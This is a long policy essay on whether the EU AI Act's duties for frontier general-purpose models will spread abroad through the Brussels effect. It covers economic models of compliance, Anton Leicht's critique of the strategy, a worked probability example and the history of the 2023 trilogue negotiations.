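# The Brussels effect as a strategy for AI safety advocates

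## The Brussels effect and the EU's rules for frontier models

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules to other countries through the EU's market, without those countries' agreement. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She argued that the EU sets rules for much of world commerce this way, in fields including antitrust, privacy, health and the environment, and that other governments can do little to stop it. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, its general law on artificial intelligence.

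One part of the Act sets safety duties for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of these companies are American. Some AI safety advocates (organisations and people who seek policy against catastrophic risks from advanced AI) work on the Act anyway, because they expect EU rules to change what American developers do for all their customers. That expectation depends on a theory of how companies behave and on what the Act requires. Much of the writing that applies this theory to the Act is about parts other than the frontier safety duties.

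### Why a company would follow EU rules outside the EU

If the EU adopts a rule stricter than anyone else's, a company that sells both in Europe and elsewhere can leave the European market, make a special version for Europe, or change its product everywhere. According to *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), five conditions must all hold for the company to change its product everywhere.

The market has to be large, both overall and for the company in question. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so its rules on recyclable parts and heavy metals in vehicles barely affected them, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers adapted. The regulator also needs capacity, meaning expert institutions with the power to punish. The European Commission, the EU's executive, imposed record fines on Microsoft and Intel. The regulator must also prefer strict rules, since a company that meets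 the strictest standard can usually ignore the others. Until the 1980s the United States had the stricter rules, and European firms adjusted to American consumer and environmental standards.

The rule must also apply to an inelastic target, meaning one that cannot move away to escape it. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU decides about food or toys, but a European tax on financial transactions could drive trading to other financial centres. Finally, the company's product or conduct must be non-divisible, meaning that one version for the whole world is easier or cheaper to run than two. Dow Chemical made its entire production conform to the EU's chemicals law, REACH, wherever it sold the goods. Film distributors, by contrast, used region codes on DVDs to keep markets separate.

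This last condition matters most, as Bradford (2021) says in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, because the other four only explain why a company obeys the EU inside the EU. Non-divisibility comes in several forms. It can be legal, as when the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. American approval made no difference, because two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe. It can be technical, when a company cannot practically separate European users or data from the rest. Most often it is a matter of cost, and sometimes of reputation, when a firm does not want to tell its other customers that it takes less care of them than of Europeans. Technical barriers may not last, which matters a good deal for software. Bradford warned in the 2014 article that they give companies a reason to invent ways around them, so a product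 that nobody can split today may be easy to split in a few years.

Charlotte Siegmann, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, put the same decision into the form of a profit comparison. In Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a company that has already decided to stay in Europe applies the EU version everywhere if

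R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F₂ − D

All the terms refer to business outside the EU. R₁ is the revenue from the EU-compliant version, and V₁ is the compliance costs that grow with its sales. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a non-compliant version. F₂ is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with the non-compliant version, and D is the cost of maintaining both versions.

The comparison leaves out the fixed cost of complying with EU law, because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe. Companies therefore tend to apply a rule worldwide if it costs a lot once and little afterwards, and only in Europe if it adds a cost for every customer or makes the product worse for people who never asked for it. D, the cost of maintaining two versions, depends on how early in production they have to diverge, which Siegmann and Anderljung describe as early or late "forking". Tesla met a European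 rule on driver assistance by weakening Autopilot there through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. This was a late fork, so D was close to zero. If a rule affects how a large AI model is trained, the company would have to train two models to offer separate versions, which makes D very large.

The effect described so far is the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside the EU because one global practice is cheaper or easier than two. In the de jure effect, governments adopt laws modelled on EU rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation produced both effects. Many websites ask visitors everywhere for consent to cookies, and several countries, including Japan and Argentina, have adopted similar rules.

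Bradford links the two effects through lobbying. Once exporters have paid to meet the EU standard, they want their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors who have not. There is little evidence for this. Bradford writes that formal copying often fails to happen, and cites American antitrust, privacy and food safety law as areas where businesses changed their practices without a change in the statutes. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme, for which anyone had demonstrated this lobbying route. Governments also copy EU law for other reasons. They may expect it to be well drafted, want smooth trade with Europe, or face pressure from the EU in negotiations. Siegmann and Anderljung count all of these as part of the Brussels effect, so their definition is broader than one that covers only market forces.

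### The forecasts of 2022

Two forecasts for the AI Act appeared in the summer of 2022, when it was still a Commission proposal. In the more confident one, Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for parts of the law. Their reasons follow Bradford's conditions fairly closely: the EU was at least 15 per cent of the world market for AI, a few multinationals dominated the industry, the United States looked unlikely to adopt stricter rules, and European customers were unlikely to start buying their AI abroad.

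In their analysis, whether an AI product would follow EU rules worldwide depended mostly on the cost of making a separate version for the EU. Medical devices were a strong candidate, because manufacturers already tend to build one device for the world and would have to repeat expensive safety studies for a second version. Credit scoring was a weak one, because national or regional companies do it under national rules. They expected the requirements on documentation, risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to spread most easily. They were less sure about the rules on training data. If those rules pushed companies to train on European data for European users, every company would end up with a separate European model and have little reason to offer it elsewhere.

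In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Alex Engler expected a weaker Brussels effect. He examined how the provisions that seemed most likely to matter abroad would interact with the way companies build their systems. For AI inside physical products, he expected worldwide conformity, since manufacturers prefer not to run two production lines. But he doubted that the EU would write those rules alone, because the Act leaves the detail to European standards bodies, which work closely with international ones and in which foreign companies and governments have seats or influence. For AI in services such as hiring, he distinguished platforms from local software. LinkedIn's algorithms draw on one worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe would affect nearly everyone. But a firm that builds a separate CV-sorting model for each client and country could follow the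 Act in Europe and skip the expensive parts elsewhere.

The two forecasts differ on chatbots. The proposal required companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Engler at Brookings expected websites to show this notice worldwide, because adding it is easy and nobody would build a second chatbot to avoid it. Siegmann and Anderljung were less certain, because it is also easy to show the notice only to visitors with a European internet address. Both points are right, and when complying and limiting compliance to Europe are both easy, the theory gives no firm prediction. The outcome then depends on habit and on what customers outside Europe think of the notice.

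For safety advocates, the larger problem is that neither forecast was mainly about frontier models. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no duties for them, and Engler did not discuss them. Siegmann and Anderljung did, under the name "foundation models", and rated a de facto effect "likely for some". They said much depended on whether the EU would amend the proposal to cover such models, how large the market for sensitive uses became, and whether compliance would require changes to the training itself. They also noted that a developer may not need to change its model if it bans the regulated uses. OpenAI's usage guidelines at the time already forbade customers to use GPT-3 for decisions on credit, employment or housing.

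Evidence on what companies have done since is still fairly weak. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, and more of them are based in the United States than in any other non-EU country. This shows that American companies pay attention to the law, but any American company with European customers has to, and a company can cite the law in a disclosure while obeying it only in Europe. The finding is therefore little evidence of whether D is large or small.

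### Few governments have copied the Act

When the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, approved the Act in 2024, it declared that the law "can set a global standard". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article on the Act and international standard-setting, traces the EU's view of itself as a global standard-setter to Bradford's theory. Siegmann and Anderljung had also thought a de jure effect likely for parts of the Act. They expected it above all in countries that trade heavily with the EU, more in China than in the United States, and within the United States more in states such as California than at the federal level. They thought the rules for sensitive uses might become the international gold standard, and that this might be the Act's most important effect.

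So far that looks too optimistic. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis surveyed other countries' plans in 2025 and found that Peru had passed AI laws that echo the European design, though analysts doubted that it could enforce them. She found only two other countries drafting similar frameworks, Brazil and Canada. Brazil's Senate had approved a bill in late 2024 after industry pressure weakened some of its provisions, but the lower house still had to vote. Canada's bill lapsed when parliament's session ended in January 2025.

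South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024 that uses the EU's terms for risk and transparency but omits most of its enforcement mechanisms. The law doesn't require outside audits, and its maximum fine is about €21,000, compared with up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover under the EU Act. Britain, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore preferred lighter approaches than the EU's. Norway is adopting the Act, but it belongs to the single market through the European Economic Area agreement, so this is closer to a treaty commitment than to imitation.

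Switzerland is the strongest evidence against the de jure effect. Siegmann and Anderljung thought imitation was most likely among close trading partners of this kind. Swiss authorities want to stay compatible with the EU to avoid penalising Swiss firms, but they still rejected a general AI law on the European model in favour of small changes to existing statutes.

Bologa collects several explanations from other scholars. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin thinks the Act is too complicated to copy because it combines product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in one text. Marco Almada and Anca Radu of the University of Luxembourg point out that the EU moved ahead of the international processes on AI at the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe. Cost is another factor, since companies must pay for much of the European procedure before they sell anything. *Will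 the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, an essay on how EU digital law spreads, likewise concludes that the EU will have limited influence over AI rules elsewhere.

This could still change. Legislatures are slow, and Bologa allows that a well-publicised AI disaster could send governments looking for a ready-made text to adopt. She also counted imitation of the Act's general scheme of risk categories, and a government could reject that scheme but still borrow the much shorter set of rules for the most capable models.

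### What the Act requires of frontier developers

Those rules apply to models, whatever people use them for. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market, which in EU law means first making them available in the EU. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that added a rough numerical test, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A provider outside the EU that places a model on the European market has the same duties as a European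 one, and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Article 53 sets the duties that all providers of such models share. They must

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it, and hand it over when the authorities request it;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
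- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model falls into the higher category. The duties are mostly transparency rules, which a safety advocate would find useful but not worth campaigning for.

The higher category is the general-purpose model with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). Governments and Parliament agreed on this threshold in the 2023 negotiations.

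A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its benchmark results, the size and quality of its training data, and how many business users it has in Europe. It can change the threshold without a new law, which matters because the threshold uses computing power as a stand-in for capability, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing power.

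The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from these high-impact capabilities and could affect the whole European market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. The preamble's examples are very similar to those a safety advocate would give: easier access to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, and loss of human control over a model that behaves in ways people did not intend.

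Article 55 gives providers of these models four further duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from the model's development and use. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. And they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft. The article states these duties briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 supplies the detail.

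These duties differ in how divisible they are, in Bradford's sense. A developer that sells the same model everywhere evaluates it once, and cannot protect the European copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while leaving an identical American copy exposed. The evaluation and security duties should therefore spread beyond the EU almost automatically. Mitigation is less certain to spread, because a developer can either retrain the model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes it for everyone, or filter its answers for European users alone. Incident reports go to an office in Brussels, and no other government need see them.

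The better-known part of the Act instead regulates AI systems by their use, and treats a system as high-risk if it serves one of a list of sensitive purposes. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides on loans, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, and show that they have done so before they sell in the EU. A simple CV-sorter trained on an office computer may well be high-risk under these rules, even though a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is not high-risk for that reason. A company that builds a recruitment tool on its own frontier model has to follow both sets of rules.

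Headlines about a postponed AI Act are mostly about the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, and people misread them when they confuse those rules with the duties for general-purpose models. An article on the trade site eTrade for all, written after the Commission missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on the high-risk category, reports that the high-risk rules were delayed while the duties for general-purpose models kept to their original schedule.

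### When each part applies

- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force, with almost no duties yet.
- 2 February 2025: eight prohibitions begin to apply, among them the bans on social scoring and on harmful manipulation.
- 2 August 2025: Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply to new general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to enforce those duties, including by fines.
- 2 December 2026: a ninth prohibition follows, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.
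- 2 August 2027: general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply as well.
- 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk systems apply, on the later dates that the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, gave them.

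## The argument for relying on EU law, and the argument against

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 are why safety advocates care about the AI Act, but a duty in European law does nothing by itself about a model trained in San Francisco. Several things have to happen in between, and it is easiest to judge the advocates' argument as a chain of five links:

1. A duty that would reduce catastrophic risk enters EU law.
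2. The duty survives later revisions of the law.
3. The Commission enforces it.
4. Frontier developers follow it outside Europe too.
5. Catastrophe becomes less likely than it would have been without the duty.

Around 2022, people who argued for working on EU policy usually gave a shorter version of the argument. They said that EU law would affect advanced AI at least in Europe, that outsiders could improve that law, and that it would spread, so anyone who wanted to shape AI should work on it. Siegmann and Anderljung studied whether the EU's rules would spread, and concluded that if they do, their design matters to the whole world. The shorter version leaves out revision and enforcement, which was natural while the Act was only a proposal, but much of the disagreement now is about enforcement.

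Advocates have sometimes stated the fourth link very confidently. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a forum post written while the AI Office was still working out how to apply the rules for general-purpose models, urged safety researchers worldwide to comment. It predicted that the EU's codes would become the baseline for the largest developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already shown willingness to sign a code of practice. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) is more careful. It expects the Code of Practice to have a global impact but calls the likely extent of imitation "hotly debated".

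### How the chain can break

*Will the EU regulations on AI matter* is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in AI safety discuss what to work on. Its author had spent a lot of time on the EU rules and wanted to hear the strongest arguments that this work was useless. The final negotiations on the Act had not yet taken place.

One danger was a law so harsh that companies would leave Europe and have no reason to follow it elsewhere. The author feared that a scandal on the scale of Cambridge Analytica could push the European Parliament into broad bans. Another danger was that the rules would not spread beyond Europe. The GDPR had spread more or less by accident, and Commission staff were surprised when Indian and Japanese officials asked to come to Brussels to discuss it.

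The author thought a third danger, ineffective rules, was by far the most likely. Developers might tick a box to confirm that their algorithm is aligned with humanity's values, much as website visitors accept cookies. Everyone would feel they had dealt with the problem, and there would be no momentum left for stronger measures, such as compulsory testing by independent experts. The fifth link would fail even though a duty to tick a box would survive any revision, cost almost nothing to enforce and spread easily.

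Nobody can judge the links in the argument separately, because the more a duty would change what developers do, the harder they will fight it when the law comes up for revision or the Commission tries to enforce it.

EU law could also matter abroad without market pressure. *Reasons why EU laws/policies might be important for AI outcomes*, another forum post, lists copying, soft power and the use of Europe as a testing ground. Copying, the de jure effect, has been rare so far. Soft power means that European practice changes what people elsewhere consider normal. The testing ground depends least on a rule's success, because advocates can apply the lessons in Washington, London or Beijing even if the rule goes badly in Europe. According to the post, people who know the subject well give all of these considerable weight, while newcomers concentrate on the Brussels effect. The post nevertheless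 judged that the EU was probably getting enough attention already.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured the strength of these links, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a useful duty has a 0.8 chance of entering EU law. If it does, it has a 0.7 chance of surviving revision. If it survives, there is a 0.5 chance that the Commission enforces it, and if the Commission does, a 0.5 chance that developers follow it worldwide. The chance that all four things happen is

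0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.14

Each link seems at least 50% likely to hold, but the chance that they all hold is only about one in seven. The fifth link is more a matter of degree than a yes-or-no question. If B is the reduction in catastrophic risk when developers follow the duty worldwide, the expected reduction from the duty is 0.14B.

Suppose that advocates can improve one link. Raising the chance of enforcement from 0.5 to 0.6 brings the product to 0.168, and raising it to 0.8 brings the product to 0.224. Raising the first link by ten points, from 0.8 to 0.9, brings the product only to about 0.158. Because the links multiply, a point gained on a weak link raises the product more than a point gained on a strong one.

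An organisation deciding where to put its next employee should care much more about these differences than about the overall probability. The employee would be wasted on a chain with a 0.6 chance of holding that lobbying can't change, but may be very useful on one with a 0.05 chance that a few people could double. For the duties in Article 55, the first link has already held, so its probability is now 1 and the product is 0.175. Advocates can't recover what they spent on getting the duties into the Act, but they can still affect the other links.

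B also has to be a gain over what would have happened anyway. If American law already makes developers do the same things, B is close to zero, even if the other links hold.

Finally, advocates have to subtract any harm their work does elsewhere. The enforcement campaign in the example adds 0.084B. Suppose it also irritates enough people in Washington to cut the chance of a good American law by five percentage points, and that this law would have been worth 2B. The loss is 0.1B, so the campaign has done more harm than good. If it cuts the chance by only two points, the loss is 0.04B and the campaign was worth running. The campaign can cause this backlash even if one of the steps it depends on fails and it brings no benefit.

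### Slow and fast take-off

The strength of the links may depend on how quickly AI advances. *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, also a forum post, applies Bradford's five conditions to two imagined futures, one with a faster "take-off" than the other. Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

In the slow take-off, private companies improve their products step by step and want European customers throughout, so all five conditions hold. In the fast one, governments and a few companies race for a prize that goes mostly to the winner, and AI development looks more like the Manhattan Project than like a series of product releases. The EU would still want to regulate, and developers would still prefer to build one version. But the post expects the other three conditions to fail:

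- **Market size.** The first to build transformative AI would gain so much money and power that giving up European sales would be worth it.
- **Regulatory capacity.** Member states would block rules that conflict with their national interests, and the EU has no diplomatic tools strong enough to change a race between outside powers.
- **Inelastic targets.** Companies that EU rules slow down would move elsewhere, or lose to competitors that did.

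The point about moving is doubtful, because the Act applies to companies that sell in Europe wherever they are based. A company in California gains nothing by relocating. It can escape the Act only by giving up its European customers, which brings back the argument about market size. The post's author also accepted in a comment that a fast take-off need not come with a government-led race, and had combined the two to keep the scenarios simple. Another commenter expected company leaders to worry increasingly about controlling their systems, and thought they might welcome outside rules that improved safety at a reasonable cost.

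The argument about the size of the prize is harder to answer. European revenue gives companies a strong reason to comply while they compete for customers, but that reason weakens if they come to believe that being first is worth more than any market. A fast take-off could also happen largely inside a company, before it places the model on the market, which is when most of the Act's duties begin. Relying on EU law therefore looks weakest in the kind of future that many safety advocates fear most.

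### Leicht's critique

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Anton Leicht urged safety advocates to stop trying to influence American developers from abroad. He uses "middle powers" to mean countries other than the United States and China, the two he expects to develop advanced AI. His main example of a failing strategy is relying on the EU's AI Act, though he is even less hopeful about treaties and UN declarations.

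Leicht accepts most of the economics behind the Brussels effect. He agrees that developers cannot realistically build a separate product for Europe, so the conditions for entering such an important market become rules about how American companies develop AI. But he doubts that the United States will tolerate this. He argues that whenever a duty becomes too annoying, a frontier developer can quickly enlist the US administration, and use its own economic weight, to get around the Code of Practice. On this view, the more burdensome a duty is, the less likely it is to be enforced. He wrote seven months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so there was no enforcement record to test his prediction against.

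He describes the Act as unpopular, repeatedly delayed and stuck with the assumptions of 2023, but concedes that these weaknesses apply least to the rules for general-purpose models. He calls the Code's chapter on safety and security "a very effective implementation tool" for those rules, so his case against the frontier duties is almost entirely about politics.

Leicht also argues that a law that uses the consumer market to change behaviour abroad works best the first time, when mid-level officials can negotiate it while few politicians or voters are watching. Companies then build their compliance systems around it, and by the time opposition forms, the law is hard to remove. He thinks this may be how the GDPR succeeded. But governments now treat AI as a matter of economic and geopolitical importance, and the US government watches closely who regulates American technology companies. He doesn't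 expect a Democratic administration to welcome European regulation again either.

This is a stronger argument against new EU laws than against defending the existing one, because the frontier duties are already in force and developers have begun to organise around them. Leicht would answer that such entrenchment protects a law less each time the EU tries it.

Leicht then asks how much the Act adds to SB 53, California's own law for frontier developers. Advocates might say that the main achievement in Europe was transparency. Leicht is unsure how much more transparency the EU secured, and finds it "extraordinary" to claim that the difference justified so much effort. That is a fair question about the past, but most of that effort has already been spent, and what matters now is the effort needed to keep and enforce the Act's duties. The comparison also assumes that California would have passed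 SB 53 without the European example and that Congress will leave the state law in place.

Some advocates say that the Act was coming anyway and that they only made it better. Leicht doubts this, because they played a substantial part in passing it and their opposition would have mattered. He adds that the answer makes little difference to what they should do next.

His other objections are about harm. Safety advocates in America, he writes, often have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European ideas of government, and the label "European-style" hurts them in the current political climate. He thinks advocacy organisations made this worse by saying publicly that they were using foreign laws and treaties to constrain the United States, which made Americans more hostile to international agreements of any kind. A quiet Brussels effect, he argues, might have spread without much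 resistance. This damage is the backlash term in the worked example, and his conclusion depends heavily on its size, but he gives no polls or votes to show how large it is.

He argues that the strategy makes advocates lose credibility in Europe. They have to ask governments to use scarce leverage against Washington for the benefit of the whole world, at a time when many of those governments' leaders regard exporting values through legislation as an expensive mistake. Advocates then lose influence on other subjects, such as national AI strategy. The safety movement is also small, so the people and money it puts into frontier regulation are not available for anything else.

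Leicht would move them to national resilience, for several reasons:

- Criminals may find rich countries with unprepared governments an attractive target for AI-assisted blackmail or terrorism, so those countries need better defences.
- If AI replaces many workers, the revenue may flow to American companies, and a middle power cannot tax and redistribute it as Washington could.
- Countries that fear falling behind might start conflicts, or use their place in the semiconductor supply chain to try to halt AI development.
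- Governments need people who take advanced AI seriously to help write their strategies, even if the result is less interest in safety regulation.

Leicht and Ball (2026) put the same advice more positively in *The Race Worth Winning*. They argue that middle powers should compete at adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies, and could even lead. But Leicht thinks it is probably good if some organisations keep their strong positions on global regulation, partly so that new ones can publicly disagree with them.

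One step in Leicht's case for resilience assumes what he is trying to show. He says that if the United States worries about misuse, it may regulate the models, but that the EU cannot do so and would have to pay for defences instead. He and the advocates disagree about whether the EU can regulate the models. If it can, a worried EU might both regulate them and pay for defences.

### Replies and rival proposals

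On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers* opened a discussion of Leicht's essay. The post's Canadian author largely agreed with Leicht, and until then had seen only one way to contribute to AI safety: winning a very competitive job at an American organisation. Anthonio Oladimeji, replying from a Nigerian perspective, objected to the choice between national interest and global safety. Oladimeji argued that a Nigerian policymaker who understands how AI systems can go wrong will protect Nigerians better and have more to offer in international negotiations. But Oladimeji shared some of Leicht's pessimism, writing that middle powers probably cannot stop the race and can only affect how it ends.

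Covi Franklin (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion a month after Leicht, in a forum post that does not address Leicht's essay. Franklin wants middle powers to set mandatory rules for every developer that operates in their territory, whatever Washington or Beijing thinks, especially on transparency and incident reporting. Franklin sees the quarrel between Europe and the Trump administration as an opportunity, because China may now take European proposals more seriously. If China agreed to some safeguards, the more cautious American companies would have a stronger argument at home, and a later president might join. Franklin admits that this takes "a heavy dose of hope", and does not answer Leicht's central point, that Washington could retaliate against governments that enforce such rules.

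European organisations have taken positions that conflict with Leicht's without replying to him. Siméon Campos's *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) presented the Code as a step towards a global standard for managing the risks of frontier AI. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, said the Code had largely improved on SaferAI's own published framework. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends that Europe fund research on protecting models against misuse, which is close to what Leicht wants. It also recommends investing in basic safety science, partly to give Europe more influence over global standards. If Leicht is right that the two aims compete for credibility, organisations that pursue both should struggle to be listened to on national strategy.

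Forethought, a research group that draws on Leicht's later work, proposes that middle powers first keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, then use it to ensure that superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. This is still an attempt to shape frontier systems from outside. Leicht leaves room for it, since he says middle powers might affect AI development again if they first became strong. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether Europe should use its leverage now or build it up first.

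### Evidence that would support each side

The best evidence for the advocates would be a case in which the Commission demands a burdensome change from an American developer, the US government objects, and the developer makes the change anyway. A company answering an easy request for information would be much weaker evidence, because Leicht expects trouble only when a duty becomes burdensome. If the Commission dropped a demand under American pressure, that would support his view. A long period without cases would be hard to interpret, because companies might be complying or the Commission might be afraid to act.

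According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. That shows some capacity to examine frontier models, but it doesn't settle Leicht's doubt about whether the Commission would dare to use it.

A developer that tests and secures its models to the European standard and sells the same models everywhere would be good evidence for the advocates' claim of worldwide compliance. Separate European versions, or models that never reach Europe, would be evidence against it. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, says the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking an American developer for access to its Mythos model. It adds that the later shutdown of another model, Fable 5, showed that the United States could cut off such access overnight without consulting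 Europe. This partly supports Leicht, because the EU's market gives it no leverage over a model that Washington will not let a company sell there. But it doesn't show that Washington can stop the Commission from enforcing rules on models that are on sale.

How much the EU duties add will depend on American politics. If federal law displaced, or pre-empted, SB 53 and the other state laws, the EU duties would add more, because fewer American rules would do the same job. If the state laws survive and developers disclose much the same things under them, Leicht's point that the gain is small becomes stronger. Evidence of backlash will be the hardest to judge. Opponents of an American safety bill may well call it European, but that hurts the advocates' case only if some of those opponents would otherwise have supported the bill.

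## The 2023 negotiations over foundation models

The first step of the strategy, getting a useful duty into EU law, succeeded in December 2023, more than two and a half years after the Commission had proposed an AI Act with no duties for the most capable models. After the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council each adopt their own version, and negotiators from all three institutions then agree on one text in closed meetings called trilogues. The government that holds the Council's presidency, which changes every six months, leads the talks for the member states.

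### Before and after ChatGPT

The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of applications to count as high-risk and placed the duties on the provider of the finished system. A company that supplied only a pre-trained model had little to do beyond cooperating with that provider. The legal researcher Cornelia Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, explains that the Commission mostly had in mind narrow models trained for one task, such as classifying images.

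In late 2021 the Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. The French presidency brought it back in 2022 by extending some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Council adopted a position along these lines on 6 December 2022 and left the details to a later act. Kutterer points out that a provider could have escaped the duties by banning high-risk uses in its terms. This version would also have done little about catastrophic risks, which the high-risk list doesn't cover.

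OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days earlier, and by January it had more than 100 million users. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, later told a Swiss newspaper that this created "enormous time pressure", according to *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a Silicon Continent blog post hostile to the Act. Legislators wanted a law before their mandates ended in spring 2024, so they added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished text instead of preparing a separate one. Mazzini now doubts that the EU should have regulated the technology at all, but the dates are consistent with his account.

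Parliament was slower than the Council, so it could still react. Its members had been arguing about general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Members on the right objected.

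In its final position of 14 June, Parliament dropped that idea and added a new Article 28b, which put duties on providers of "foundation models", then the usual name for general-purpose models. Providers would have had to look for ways a model might harm people, their rights, the environment or democratic institutions, reduce those risks, and involve independent experts in the work. This was the first time one of the EU institutions had proposed regulating a model regardless of how customers used it.

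### The companies and the three governments

Companies lobbied hard against this. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered in 2023 up to mid-October. Of these, 185 were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society. Senior Commission officials held 97 such meetings, 84 of them with industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would leave Europe if it could not comply, then took it back. In August the US government sent suggested edits, including one that would have required the experts who check foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent.

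By October the negotiators were discussing tiers of rules for foundation models. The heaviest duties, including regular checks by outside auditors, would apply only to "very capable" models. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier. Microsoft told governments that the Act should deal only with the most capable models. Google wanted negotiators to reject the top tier.

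The talks then broke down over a different objection. On 10 November Germany, France and Italy came out strongly against Parliament's approach (Hogan Lovells, *The AI Act is coming*), and Parliament's negotiators walked out. In a joint paper, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first (Euractiv, 2023). Developers would publish model cards, short technical descriptions of their models. This position was far from the text France had put forward during its own EU Council presidency. The governments argued that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" (quoted in TechInformed).

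France and Germany each had a company to protect. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks, and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had just raised $500 million. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and adviser to Mistral, wrote that the rules would in effect ban European language models, and he helped start an open letter against them that 150 European companies signed. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, told a meeting of officials and industry representatives from France, Germany and Italy that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home. The link between the companies and the governments' position is therefore well documented, but there is little public record of what the companies asked for in private.

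This also complicates Bradford's condition that the regulator must prefer strict rules. Strict rules for frontier models placed little burden on Europe while nearly all the developers were American. Once France and Germany hoped to have frontier developers of their own, their governments began to argue, as Microsoft and OpenAI already had in Brussels, that the law should regulate applications and not the technology itself.

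### How the threshold came down to 10^25

Spain, which held the Council presidency, sought a compromise. Its draft of 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), created a class of models with systemic risk. A model could qualify through high-impact capabilities, which were presumed if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or through its reach, which was presumed if it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Spain told the other governments that the obligations were "very limited" and that providers would meet them through codes of practice. But France, Germany and Italy did not support the draft, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

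The last trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December. Within 22 hours the negotiators had settled the rules for foundation models, with the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute.

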